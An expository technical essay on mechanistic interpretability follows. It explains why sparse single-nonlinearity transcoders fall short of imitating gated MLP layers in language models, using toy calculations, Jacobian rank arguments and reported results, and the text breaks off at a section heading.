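# What sparse one-nonlinearity replacements for MLP layers cannot represent

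## What a transcoder computes and what it means for it to fall short

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Researchers attempt this because people design how a model learns, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In language models, much of the difficulty comes from the MLP layers, wide nonlinear layers whose individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead study a transcoder, a second layer that is wider but mostly inactive on any given token, and is trained to imitate the first. In practice, a transcoder leaves part of the original layer's output unexplained. Some researchers attribute this to size and training, while others think that a layer of this form lacks parts it would need.

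### The layer to replace

A transformer language model holds one vector for each token of text and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block adds to the vector twice:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the vector has 2,560 entries and each MLP layer has 10,240 hidden units, or neurons.

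In the older design, a neuron takes one weighted sum of its inputs, sets it to zero if it is negative (the ReLU function), and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the output. Recent open models such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama use a gated MLP instead. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write it as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

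where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the same input, $g$ and $u$, and outputs $\sigma(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the neuron outputs nearly the plain product $g\,u$. A transcoder has no part that multiplies two readings of its input, and the cost of imitating one is a dispute of its own.

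The usual reason for not reading neurons directly is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Two features can share a single number if both are rarely present, with one raising the number and the other lowering it. Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. On this account, a neuron responds to many unrelated things because many features overlap on it. A layer may also compute more functions than it has neurons, such as many AND gates at once, which is called computation in superposition.

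### The transcoder

Others had floated the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the ones to explore it in detail. The formula is short:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an encoder direction $e_i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoder direction $d_i$. Together with a bias, they make up one latent. The layer takes the dot product of the input with $e_i$, adds the bias, applies the nonlinearity $f$ to get an activation $z_i$, and adds $z_i d_i$ to the output. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to match the MLP's output rather than reconstruct its own input, so it has to imitate the MLP's computation.

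Three choices of $f$ are common. ReLU zeroes negative values. JumpReLU passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise returns zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU and trained on the loss

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

in which a larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active latents at the price of more error. The penalty has a side effect: it also rewards smaller activations, so the latents that do fire come out too weak. Later recipes therefore use penalties that level off, or TopK, which fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no penalty.

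A transcoder makes the arithmetic between layers simple enough for a person to follow. With attention patterns held constant, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to a later layer's latent $j$ is $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$. The first factor depends on the prompt, and the second depends only on the weights. The original MLP doesn't allow this split, because its nonlinearity makes both factors depend on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the split to infer, without looking at any of the text, that a latent in the small model GPT-2 fires on semicolons inside academic citations. They then checked the text and confirmed the inference.

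*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same arithmetic to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. It uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

### How to score the imitation

Two numbers describe a transcoder's size. Width is the total number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on a token. One measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the true output. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Another measure is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer. KL divergence measures this change directly, while Dunefsky and colleagues used the increase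 in the model's prediction loss.

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers, an L0 of 235 and a normalized error of 21.7 percent. On a smaller 18-layer research model, they reached an error of 11.5 percent at an L0 of 88. But when they replaced that model's MLPs with transcoders, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones.

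FVU can be a poor measure of how well a replacement preserves the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder, trained on squared error, that used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A version trained on the model's predictions and later activations used two latents for that neighbourhood.

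Attribution graphs handle the shortfall with error nodes. On a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compute the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's and add it back as a constant, so the corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly. They call the part the transcoder misses "dark matter". But an error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation. On one prompt, a request for malware typed in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

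The last measure, Jacobian alignment, compares how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix whose entry $(a,b)$ is the derivative of output $a$ with respect to input $b$. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, each flattened into a vector. It can reveal when a transcoder's output matches the MLP's but depends on the input differently.

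### Four latents worked in numbers

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a layer that returns the absolute value of each input. With two inputs the target is $y = (|x_1|, |x_2|)$, and four ReLU latents with zero biases match it exactly:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder | Activation at $x=(0.5,\,-0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
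| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 0.8 |

The output is (0.5, 0.8), as it should be. L0 is 2 and FVU is 0.

With TopK at $k=1$, only latent 4 stays active in the example, and the output becomes (0, 0.8). If both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is 1/6. The variance of the true output is also 1/6, so FVU is 1, no better than always returning the mean output. Refitting the decoders by least squares reduces FVU to 0.25. Each latent now also adds half its value to the other coordinate, which is the best guess when that coordinate is known only to be smaller. The output in the example becomes (0.4, 0.8).

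The Jacobians give a less cheerful picture:

$$J_{\text{true}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad J_{\text{before refit}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad J_{\text{after refit}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The refit cuts the error by three quarters but lowers alignment with the true Jacobian from 0.71 to 0.63. The first output now depends on the second input, which it did not in the original layer.

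Adding latents can lower FVU without fixing alignment. Suppose the transcoder still has $k=1$ but now has 40 encoder directions spaced evenly around the circle, and each latent's decoder is the absolute value of its encoder. The selected latent's encoder direction is then always within 4.5 degrees of the input, and FVU falls below 1 percent. However, alignment returns to 0.71 and stays there no matter how many more directions one adds.

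### Three facts that follow from the formula

With ReLU or JumpReLU, each latent's activation depends on $x$ only through $e_i\cdot x$, so it is a ridge function. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (Ismailov, 2020) explains that such a function is constant on every hyperplane perpendicular to its direction, here $e_i$. With TopK, the value before selection is still a ridge function, but whether it is kept depends on all the other latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) selects among the latents of all layers at once.

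The ridge form has consequences. Ameisen and colleagues give a neat one, using an input that is the sum of one vector for each of two digits. Because $e\cdot x$ is linear, its values on 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same total as its values on 1+3 and 2+4. If a latent fires on both of the former, it must fire on at least one of the latter. So no single latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. (TopK escapes the letter of this argument, since its cut-off moves from input to input.)

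With $k$ latents active, a transcoder's output is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus a weighted sum of $k$ decoder directions, so it lies in an affine subspace (a flat sheet that need not pass through the origin) of at most $k$ dimensions. One open transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has an L0 of 47, while the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. The limit matters for groups of inputs that share the same active latents. Over such a group, the transcoder's output can vary in at most $k$ directions, however the MLP's output varies. The limit is weaker for individual outputs, because any single vector lies on some line and another token can activate a different set of latents.

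The same counting applies to derivatives. As long as the set of active latents does not change, the transcoder's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{TC}}(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

Each term is a matrix of rank one, so the sum has rank at most $k$, as Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, point out. The gated MLP's Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x)=W_{\text{down}}\big[\text{diag}(\sigma'(g)\odot u)\,W_{\text{gate}}+\text{diag}(\sigma(g))\,W_{\text{up}}\big]$$

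which sums over all 10,240 neurons and has no built-in reason to be of low rank. Linear algebra then sets a ceiling on alignment. If $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $J_{\text{MLP}}$, the best matrix of rank $k$ reaches $\sqrt{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2\,/\,\sum_i s_i^2}$. In the toy both singular values are 1, so with $k=1$ the ceiling is $1/\sqrt2$, the 0.71 that no amount of width could raise.

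This ceiling probably doesn't explain all of the trouble in real models. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3. When they kept only as many of the MLP's own neurons as the transcoder had active latents, which limits the rank in the same way, alignment in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with transcoders. Olah gives a reason not to aim for a perfect match. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons, he expects one large singular value for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. The nine are by-products of superposition that a transcoder doesn't need to copy.

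### What "cannot represent" can mean

People who say that a transcoder cannot represent some computation may have quite different complaints in mind.

The claim that a transcoder cannot represent an MLP layer may mean that no transcoder of any size equals it. A ReLU transcoder of finite width is piecewise linear, and JumpReLU and TopK also allow jumps between the linear pieces. A product of two inputs is curved everywhere, so no finite transcoder can match it, or a gated neuron, exactly. An exact match is possible when the original layer has the right form. In the *Sparse Transformer* (2026) testbed, each MLP is a ReLU layer followed by TopK, and a transcoder with the same 8,192 units can copy it exactly. But exactness is a poor standard for real models, since nobody needs zero error.

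Or they may mean that an accurate transcoder would be impractical. The universal approximation theorem shows that one hidden layer with enough ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. A large enough transcoder can therefore approximate an MLP there, including any products the MLP computes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could train or read that transcoder, and it would be useless otherwise.

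Low error is easy to achieve if either the number of active latents per input (L0) or the total number of latents is unrestricted. Copying an ungated ReLU MLP neuron by neuron gives a transcoder with zero error, but it is no easier to interpret because the same neurons are active on each input. A TopK transcoder with $k=1$ can instead work as a lookup table. If latent $j$ has encoder $p_j$ and bias $-\|p_j\|^2/2$, the active latent is the one whose $p_j$ is nearest the input, and its decoder only has to produce the MLP's output at that point. L0 is then 1 and the error can be made arbitrarily small by adding points, but a grid with ten points per axis already needs $10^{20}$ latents in 20 dimensions.

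Approximation theory gives some idea of how bad the middle ground can get. *On best approximation by multivariate ridge functions* (2024) proves that, for the hardest functions of $d$ variables with $r$ bounded derivatives, the error of a sum of $n$ ordinary ridge functions shrinks no faster than $n^{-r/(d-1)}$. At that rate, with $d=21$ and $r=2$, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many terms. A trained MLP layer is surely far from the hardest case, because it is itself built from some ten thousand neurons, so the bound doesn't estimate how many features a transcoder would need. Lindsey and colleagues nonetheless expect that capturing all the computation in a model would take "an astronomical number of features".

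The most important practical questions are therefore how much error remains at a usable size and how fast it falls as width grows. The open transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed give a sense of usable sizes, with at most about 150 active latents per token and up to 262,000 latents per layer.

The remaining complaint is that a transcoder can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently. The refitted toy did this on a small scale. Olah gives a purer example, again with absolute values, in which the transcoder has all the latents it needs. He made 5 percent of the training data a single repeated input, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that recognized this input and produced the whole output for it, and the ordinary latents for the three coordinates rotated so that they did not activate on it. The original layer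 treats this input like any other. The transcoder memorized it because the pressure towards sparsity favors one active latent over three. When Olah added a penalty on the mismatch between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorizing latent disappeared, though the ordinary ones stayed slightly rotated.

Olah presents this as a preliminary note on a toy model, but there are signs in real models of the same problem, which a low FVU would not reveal. In *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip intermediate steps that the model takes, and they present evidence from language models. Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement by perturbing it and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about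 0.8, and the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

### Five views

Five views of why transcoders fall short, and of what to do about it, run through the literature.

- The most conservative holds that the form is adequate and that wider dictionaries and better training will close most of the gap.
- Others answer that gated MLPs multiply, so a replacement layer should contain products and not approximate them with piles of one-directional latents.
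- Lindsey and colleagues, and independently Oldfield and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, want the basic unit to be a whole linear map that switches on for a few inputs, which lifts the limit on rank.
- Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that the MLP's own neurons, cut down to the strongest few on each token, already follow the model's computation more faithfully than most learned latents do.
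- The most radical view shares the worry behind Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, that decomposing activations yields "features of the activations, not features of the model", and concludes that researchers should take apart the weights themselves, or train models whose weights a person can read.

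## The view that more width and better training will close the gap

The most conservative of the five views is that the remaining error comes from the transcoder's size and training, so its single nonlinearity can stay. The best evidence for this view comes from two small experiments in which researchers knew the correct solution in advance and a transcoder could represent it exactly, but training did not find it.

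### What one nonlinearity can do in principle

One standard proof of the universal approximation theorem shows what the latents of a very wide transcoder could be doing. It starts with a function of one variable. Each ReLU latent adds a kink, a point where the slope of the output changes, so a row of them can draw any broken line. For example, five latents approximate $t^2$ between 0 and 1:

$$t^2 \approx 0.2\,\text{ReLU}(t)+0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4}\text{ReLU}(t-0.2j)$$

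Five mirror-image latents cover the negative side. The error is never more than 0.01, and doubling the number of latents cuts it to 0.0025.

For a function of many variables, the proof uses a finite sum of waves to approximate the function, each wave varying along only one direction. Each wave depends on a single projection of the input, so latents that share an encoder direction can approximate it with kinks, as in the one-variable case. The sum of these approximations then approximates the whole function.

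In this construction, though, greater accuracy requires more active latents as well as more width, because a ReLU latent stays active for every input beyond its kink. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the ten-latent approximation of $t^2$ has 3 latents active on average, and the twenty-latent approximation has 5.5.

Error can fall faster with width than the worst-case rate for ridge functions suggests. If a function's Fourier transform falls off quickly enough, the mean squared error of the best layer of $n$ units shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, in any number of dimensions. But here too, $n is the total number of units, not the number active at a time. So the view also has to assume that an MLP layer is roughly a compressed version of a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. If that is true, a transcoder only has to undo the compression.

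### The founding comparison of 2024

The first substantial evidence came from Dunefsky and colleagues, who compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. The SAE has an advantage because it receives the vector it has to reproduce, while the transcoder receives only the MLP's input and has to compute the output in one step. If a single nonlinearity were a serious handicap, we would expect the transcoder to perform worse.

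The researchers trained several transcoders and several SAEs on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They put each one into its model and measured L0 and the increase in prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and the gap between them seemed to widen with model size. The comparison favored transcoders in one respect, because the researchers lacked the compute to tune the learning rate separately for SAEs and used the rate they had tuned on transcoders.

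They also rated 50 random latents from the transcoder and 50 from an SAE, this time one trained on the MLP's inputs, without knowing which latents came from which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. Sixteen of the 38 SAE latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the 41 transcoder latents.

A third test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ latents that varied most across 100 such prompts, zeroed the rest, and did the same with the MLP's own neurons. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder preserved more of the behaviour than the neurons did. Adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised every two-digit year equally. Even without that latent, the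 transcoder did not match the original layer's full performance.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even in 2024 and other methods have since replaced the plain ReLU transcoder trained with a penalty on activation size. All three models also have ungated MLPs, so the comparison could not test how well transcoders handle the multiplication in gated MLPs.

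### What scale has bought since

Ameisen and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on their 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error figures they reported came from the largest in each series. As the transcoders grew, error fell on both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant on the 18-layer model and fell on Haiku. Automated ratings of the latents' interpretability also improved. These results fit the view, and Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the dark matter to dictionaries too small to hold a latent for every concept the model represents.

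The series does not isolate the effect of width, because larger transcoders also trained for longer. In their attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues report large but diminishing returns from adding latents, and the biggest improvement came from letting latents write to later layers. On one example prompt, with 10 million latents in both cases, they could trace 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 percent with ordinary transcoders. The rest came from error nodes.

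Wider transcoders also did worse in some ways. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. As the transcoder grew, individual latents covered fewer of these contexts. Larger transcoders also seemed to match the original model slightly less well when the researchers perturbed both in the same way. Compute also limits width. The researchers estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents takes about 210 GPU-hours for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and one with 5 million takes about 3,800 for Gemma 2 9B.

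Better training may be a cheaper route. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released transcoders for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their training penalizes deviations from a chosen L0, which avoids the pressure towards weak activations. Many of their transcoders also have a skip connection, a single linear map that runs from input to output on every token:

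$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{skip}}x$$

A linear skip connection computes whatever part of the MLP is linear, so no latents have to approximate it. Adding the connection lowered FVU at a given L0, but the replacement still has only one nonlinearity.

McDougall and colleagues also finetuned some of their models on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, so that latents would capture what affects the model's predictions. The choice of objective also matters when comparing transcoders with other methods. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that a method for decomposing weights beat transcoders trained on squared error, but notes that some of the advantage may come from the training signal, since only the weight method had been trained on KL divergence. The paper therefore includes a control in which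 the transcoders are retrained on KL divergence.

Recent results from image generators show that transcoder error can be very low at a usable sparsity, but that it is easy to misread without the number of active latents (L0). *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium, which process image and text in separate streams. On FLUX's text stream, normalized squared error was 0.1 to 2.9 percent, with 16 to 232 latents active. On its image stream, the error was 4 to 23 percent. SD3.5-medium had a lower image-stream error of 1.3 to 6.2 percent, but with 867 to 2,986 latents active. The sparsity setting was the same for both models, but latent activations in SD3.5-medium were about ten times smaller, so the sparsity penalty had less effect.

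### A model whose true latents are known

Nobody knows the right latents for an ordinary language model, so nobody can check whether a transcoder has found them. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by training a small language model, whose MLP layers are already wide and sparse, on children's stories. Only eight of a layer's 8,192 neurons are active on each token, so the output is a sum of eight known vectors. Each neuron has a key, the direction it responds to, and a value, the vector it adds. *Sparse Transformer* then trains a transcoder on the middle layer with the same width and number of active latents, so the transcoder could have copied the layer exactly.

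The transcoder reached a normalized error of about 1 percent, against nearly 4 percent for an SAE of the same size. Matching each true vector with the most similar learned one gave an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for values and 0.56 for keys, or angles of about 45 and 56 degrees. Random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder had found much of the structure, but it was far from copying the layer even though its outputs were almost right. Three random seeds gave nearly identical averages. Allowing 16 active latents raised the scores only to 0.72 and 0.59, and a Matryoshka variant, which is designed to arrange latents from general to specific, did worse on every measure.

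The transcoder had the correct form, so training must have settled on a different solution. One likely reason is that many solutions give nearly the same error. For example, missing a neuron that rarely fires adds little to the total error. Keys are also less constrained than values. The output determines what a latent must write, but any encoder direction that picks out the same tokens works, and real inputs probably allow many such directions. That would explain why keys came out worse.

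A result from Shabalin and Piotrowski on a real model fits this explanation. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they initialized the transcoder's encoders near the directions of the MLP's own neurons instead of at random. Training reached the same loss faster, but the latents were very different. With this initialization, 92 percent of latents had an encoder with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start.

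*Sparse Transformer* also offers some support for the premise that an ordinary MLP is a compressed sparse layer. In a second experiment, a dense layer with only 1,024 neurons learned to imitate the sparse one with an error of 7.8 percent. Each dense neuron carried traces of about 150 sparse neurons, and the trace of any one sparse neuron was concentrated on about 20 dense ones. So this kind of compression can produce neurons that respond to many unrelated things. The experiment does not show whether the MLPs of large models arose from anything similar. The natural next experiment would be to train a transcoder on the dense copy and see whether it recovers the original neurons.

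### When the objective rewards memorizing

The absolute-value layer of Olah, which two ReLU latents per coordinate represent exactly, shows in more detail how training can pass over a correct solution. In the basic setup, each coordinate of an input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Trained on such inputs, the transcoder finds almost exactly these latents. (This is with a penalty that levels off as activations grow, and so comes close to counting active latents. Under the ordinary penalty the transcoder learned duplicates.)

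The latent that memorizes the repeated input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, makes this contribution to the output:

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(c\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Suppose $c=2$ and $b=5$. On the repeated input, $p\cdot x=3$, so the activation is 1 and the output is exactly $p$. On other inputs, the latent fires only if the first three coordinates add up to more than 2.5. Even when all three are nonzero, that happens only about once in 400.

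The first ordinary latent can switch off on $p$ if its encoder rotates from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,-0.5,-0.5)$ (omitting later coordinates, which are all zero). Its output is still correct when only the first of the three coordinates is nonzero, but on $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ it returns 0.5 instead of 0.8. Memorizing $p$ introduces errors on inputs where these coordinates are nonzero together. It is worthwhile only if the benefit of using one active latent on $p$ instead of three outweighs those errors.

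The saving grows with how often $p$ appears and how heavily the loss penalizes active latents. There is no saving if $p$ never recurs, or if there is no penalty, since three active latents then add no more to the loss than one. Olah varied both factors and found that their product determined whether memorizing latents formed.

His Jacobian penalty works against memorizing because the two Jacobians differ sharply at $p$, where their first three rows and columns are

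$$J_{\text{true}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{memorizing}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\2&2&2\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs match exactly at this point, but the squared difference between the matrices is 27. Computing whole Jacobians during training would take a lot of compute, so Olah multiplied both by the same random vector and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average.

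A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can contribute a large derivative while hardly activating, so its ordinary sparsity penalty is small. The penalty that levels off helped considerably with this problem too.

The transcoder in the toy model could represent the correct solution throughout. Repeating one input caused the failure, and an extra loss term mostly fixed it, which points to the training objective as the cause. More width would probably not have helped, since memorizing the repeated input requires a spare latent and width adds more of them. But the toy was built so that a sparse ReLU solution exists, and a gated MLP may not have one. The toy shows that a bad objective can make a transcoder unfaithful, but not how many of the failures in real models have this cause.

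### Error that stays and latents that change

If size were the main problem, error should keep falling towards zero as width grows. For SAEs there is evidence that it does not. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes a scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on a model of the GPT-4 series. With $n$ latents in total and $k$ active, the error is

$$L(n,k)=A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)}+B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as width increases, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second is a floor that does not depend on width. If the error were 12 percent and the floor 8 percent, unlimited width would remove only a third of the error. Gao and colleagues began with a version that had no floor and added one when results from a wider range of widths showed the error levelling off. A steady decline over a narrow range of widths is therefore weak evidence that the gap will close.

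The floor for SAEs need not apply to transcoders, which had about a quarter of the SAE's error in the Sparse Transformer experiment. The floor also depends on $k$, and a defender of this view can reply that better training might lower it. But Lindsey and colleagues saw transcoders level off at high compute as well, so the defender needs to explain what the remaining error consists of.

Anyone who holds this view also has to explain why two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92 percent of an SAE's latents had a match in a second run at a width of 512, but only 55 percent did at 32,768, although the wider SAE also had twice as many latents active. For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 9,800 matched latents at a width of about 32,000 and only 22,000 at a million. If wider dictionaries were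 uncovering more and more of the model's real features, the number of matches should have grown much faster.

The best defence of this view comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which finds that SAE latents that don't reappear in another run still span nearly the same low-dimensional subspaces there. On this account, the important region of the space is the same across runs, and only the directions within it differ. That would make the instability fairly harmless for reconstruction, but it is more serious for anyone reading an attribution graph, because each node is one particular direction and a different seed would give different nodes. Olah treats a clumsy choice of latents as a lesser problem than a wrong mechanism, because clumsy latents make a model harder to understand without making the explanation false. Width can help with clumsy latents, for example by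 covering a curved family of features with many separate latents, but fixing a wrong mechanism requires a different objective and possibly a different layer.

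## The view that products of inputs must be represented as products

Each latent in a transcoder reads the input along one direction, however wide or well trained the transcoder is, while a gated neuron reads along two and multiplies the results. According to the second view, this mismatch is a main reason why transcoders fall short, so the replacement layer should contain products of its own. Some algebra shows that a transcoder needs few resources to approximate one product, but vastly more to approximate many at once.

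### Why no finite sum of ReLU latents equals a product

Suppose the input contains two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and let $F(x,y)$ be some function of them. Pick two values of each and compute

$$F(a,b)-F(a',b)-F(a,b')+F(a',b')$$

For $F=xy$, this combination equals $(a-a')(b-b')$, which is the area of the rectangle with those four corners, up to sign. It is zero for any linear function, with or without a constant term. A finite transcoder is linear in patches, whichever of the three nonlinearities it uses, so some small rectangle lies entirely inside one patch. On that rectangle the combination is zero for the transcoder but not for the product, so the two must differ at one or more corners.

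The same argument gives a minimum error. The absolute errors at the rectangle's four corners must add up to at least its area, so the largest is at least a quarter of that area. A transcoder that is linear over a 0.2 by 0.2 rectangle is therefore off by at least 0.01 at one or more of the corners.

### The price of one product

A sum of ReLU latents can approximate a product by way of squares:

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}=s^2-d^2,\qquad s=\frac{x+y}{2},\quad d=\frac{x-y}{2}$$

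Each square depends on a single projection of the input, so a broken line like the earlier one for $t^2$ can approximate it. If $x$ and $y$ lie between −1 and 1, so do $s$ and $d$. Suppose each broken line has $n$ pieces of equal length that meet the curve at their ends. A piece of length $h$ rises above $t^2$ by at most $h^2/4$, which is $1/n^2$ when $h=2/n$. Both approximations are never too low, so their difference is also off by at most $1/n^2$.

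When $n$ is even, $n$ pieces take $n$ latents, so the product takes $2n$. The averages below are over independent $x$ and $y$, each uniform between −1 and 1. The FVU is then $1.6/n^4$.

| Pieces per square | Latents | Active on average | Largest error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.0625 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.016% |
| 20 | 40 | 7.7 | 0.0025 | 0.001% |
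| 100 | 200 | 34.3 | 0.0001 | under 0.00001% |

The four latents in the first row compute $(|x+y|-|x-y|)/2$, which is the smaller of $|x|$ and $|y|$ with the sign of the product $xy$. For $x=0.5$ and $y=-0.8$ it gives −0.5, while the true product is −0.4.

No choice of encoder directions improves the rate. Each ReLU latent has its kink along one straight line, and $N$ lines cut the plane into at most roughly $N^2/2$ patches. The rectangle argument extends to patches of any convex shape, so the largest error on each patch is at least a fixed fraction of the patch's area. The largest error overall therefore cannot shrink faster than $1/N^2$, and the construction above achieves that rate.

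These results count against the view that multiplication explains the whole shortfall. Eight latents, two or three of them active, leave less than 1 percent of a product's variance unexplained. The derivatives are also tolerably accurate. With the four latents in the first row, the cosine similarity between the approximation's gradient and the true gradient $(y,x)$ averages 0.88. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a Jacobian alignment of only about 0.3 in a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, which is too far below 0.88 for coarse approximation of individual products to explain.

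### The price of many products

The number of active latents becomes a problem when a layer computes many products. Suppose a layer has 100 nonnegative input features and needs the product of each of the 4,950 pairs. If five features are present on a given token, only ten products are nonzero. But the latents for the pair $(i,j)$ read $x_i+x_j$ and $x_i-x_j$. If only $x_i$ is present, both readings are nonzero, so both latents are active and their contributions cancel. Since 485 pairs include at least one present feature, 970 latents are active to produce ten nonzero products, even at the minimum of two latents per pair.

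A transcoder can keep most of these latents from firing by making their biases more negative, but then it drops the small products too. This is harmless if the features are only ever 0 or 1, because the product is then an AND. The single latent $\text{ReLU}(x_i+x_j-1)$ computes it exactly and fires only when both features are present. So multiplication is hard for a sparse layer only where the strengths of the inputs matter as well as their presence. The view depends on this being common in language models, which is an empirical question.

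TopK reduces the number of active latents needed to approximate a single square, $t^2$. Latent $j$ has the value $p_j t-p_j^2/2$, as in the lookup table with $k=1$, so TopK selects the latent whose $p_j$ is nearest $t$. With a decoder weight of 2, its output is $2p_jt-p_j^2$, the tangent to $t^2$ at $p_j$. With points 0.2 apart, 11 latents reach an error of 0.01 with one active, while the ReLU version needs three active on average.

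The trick fails when the latents for both squares are subject to the same TopK limit. Take $x=1$ and $y=0.6$, so that $s=0.8$ and $d=0.2$, and let $k=2$. The best latent for $s^2$ has value 0.32, its two neighbours each have 0.30, and the best latent for $d^2$ has only 0.02. TopK keeps two latents for $s^2$ and none for $d^2$, so the output is 1.24 instead of 0.6. Training would adjust the decoders to reduce this error, but TopK would still favor the larger projection, and the product depends on the difference between the two squares.

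### What a strongly active gated neuron selects for

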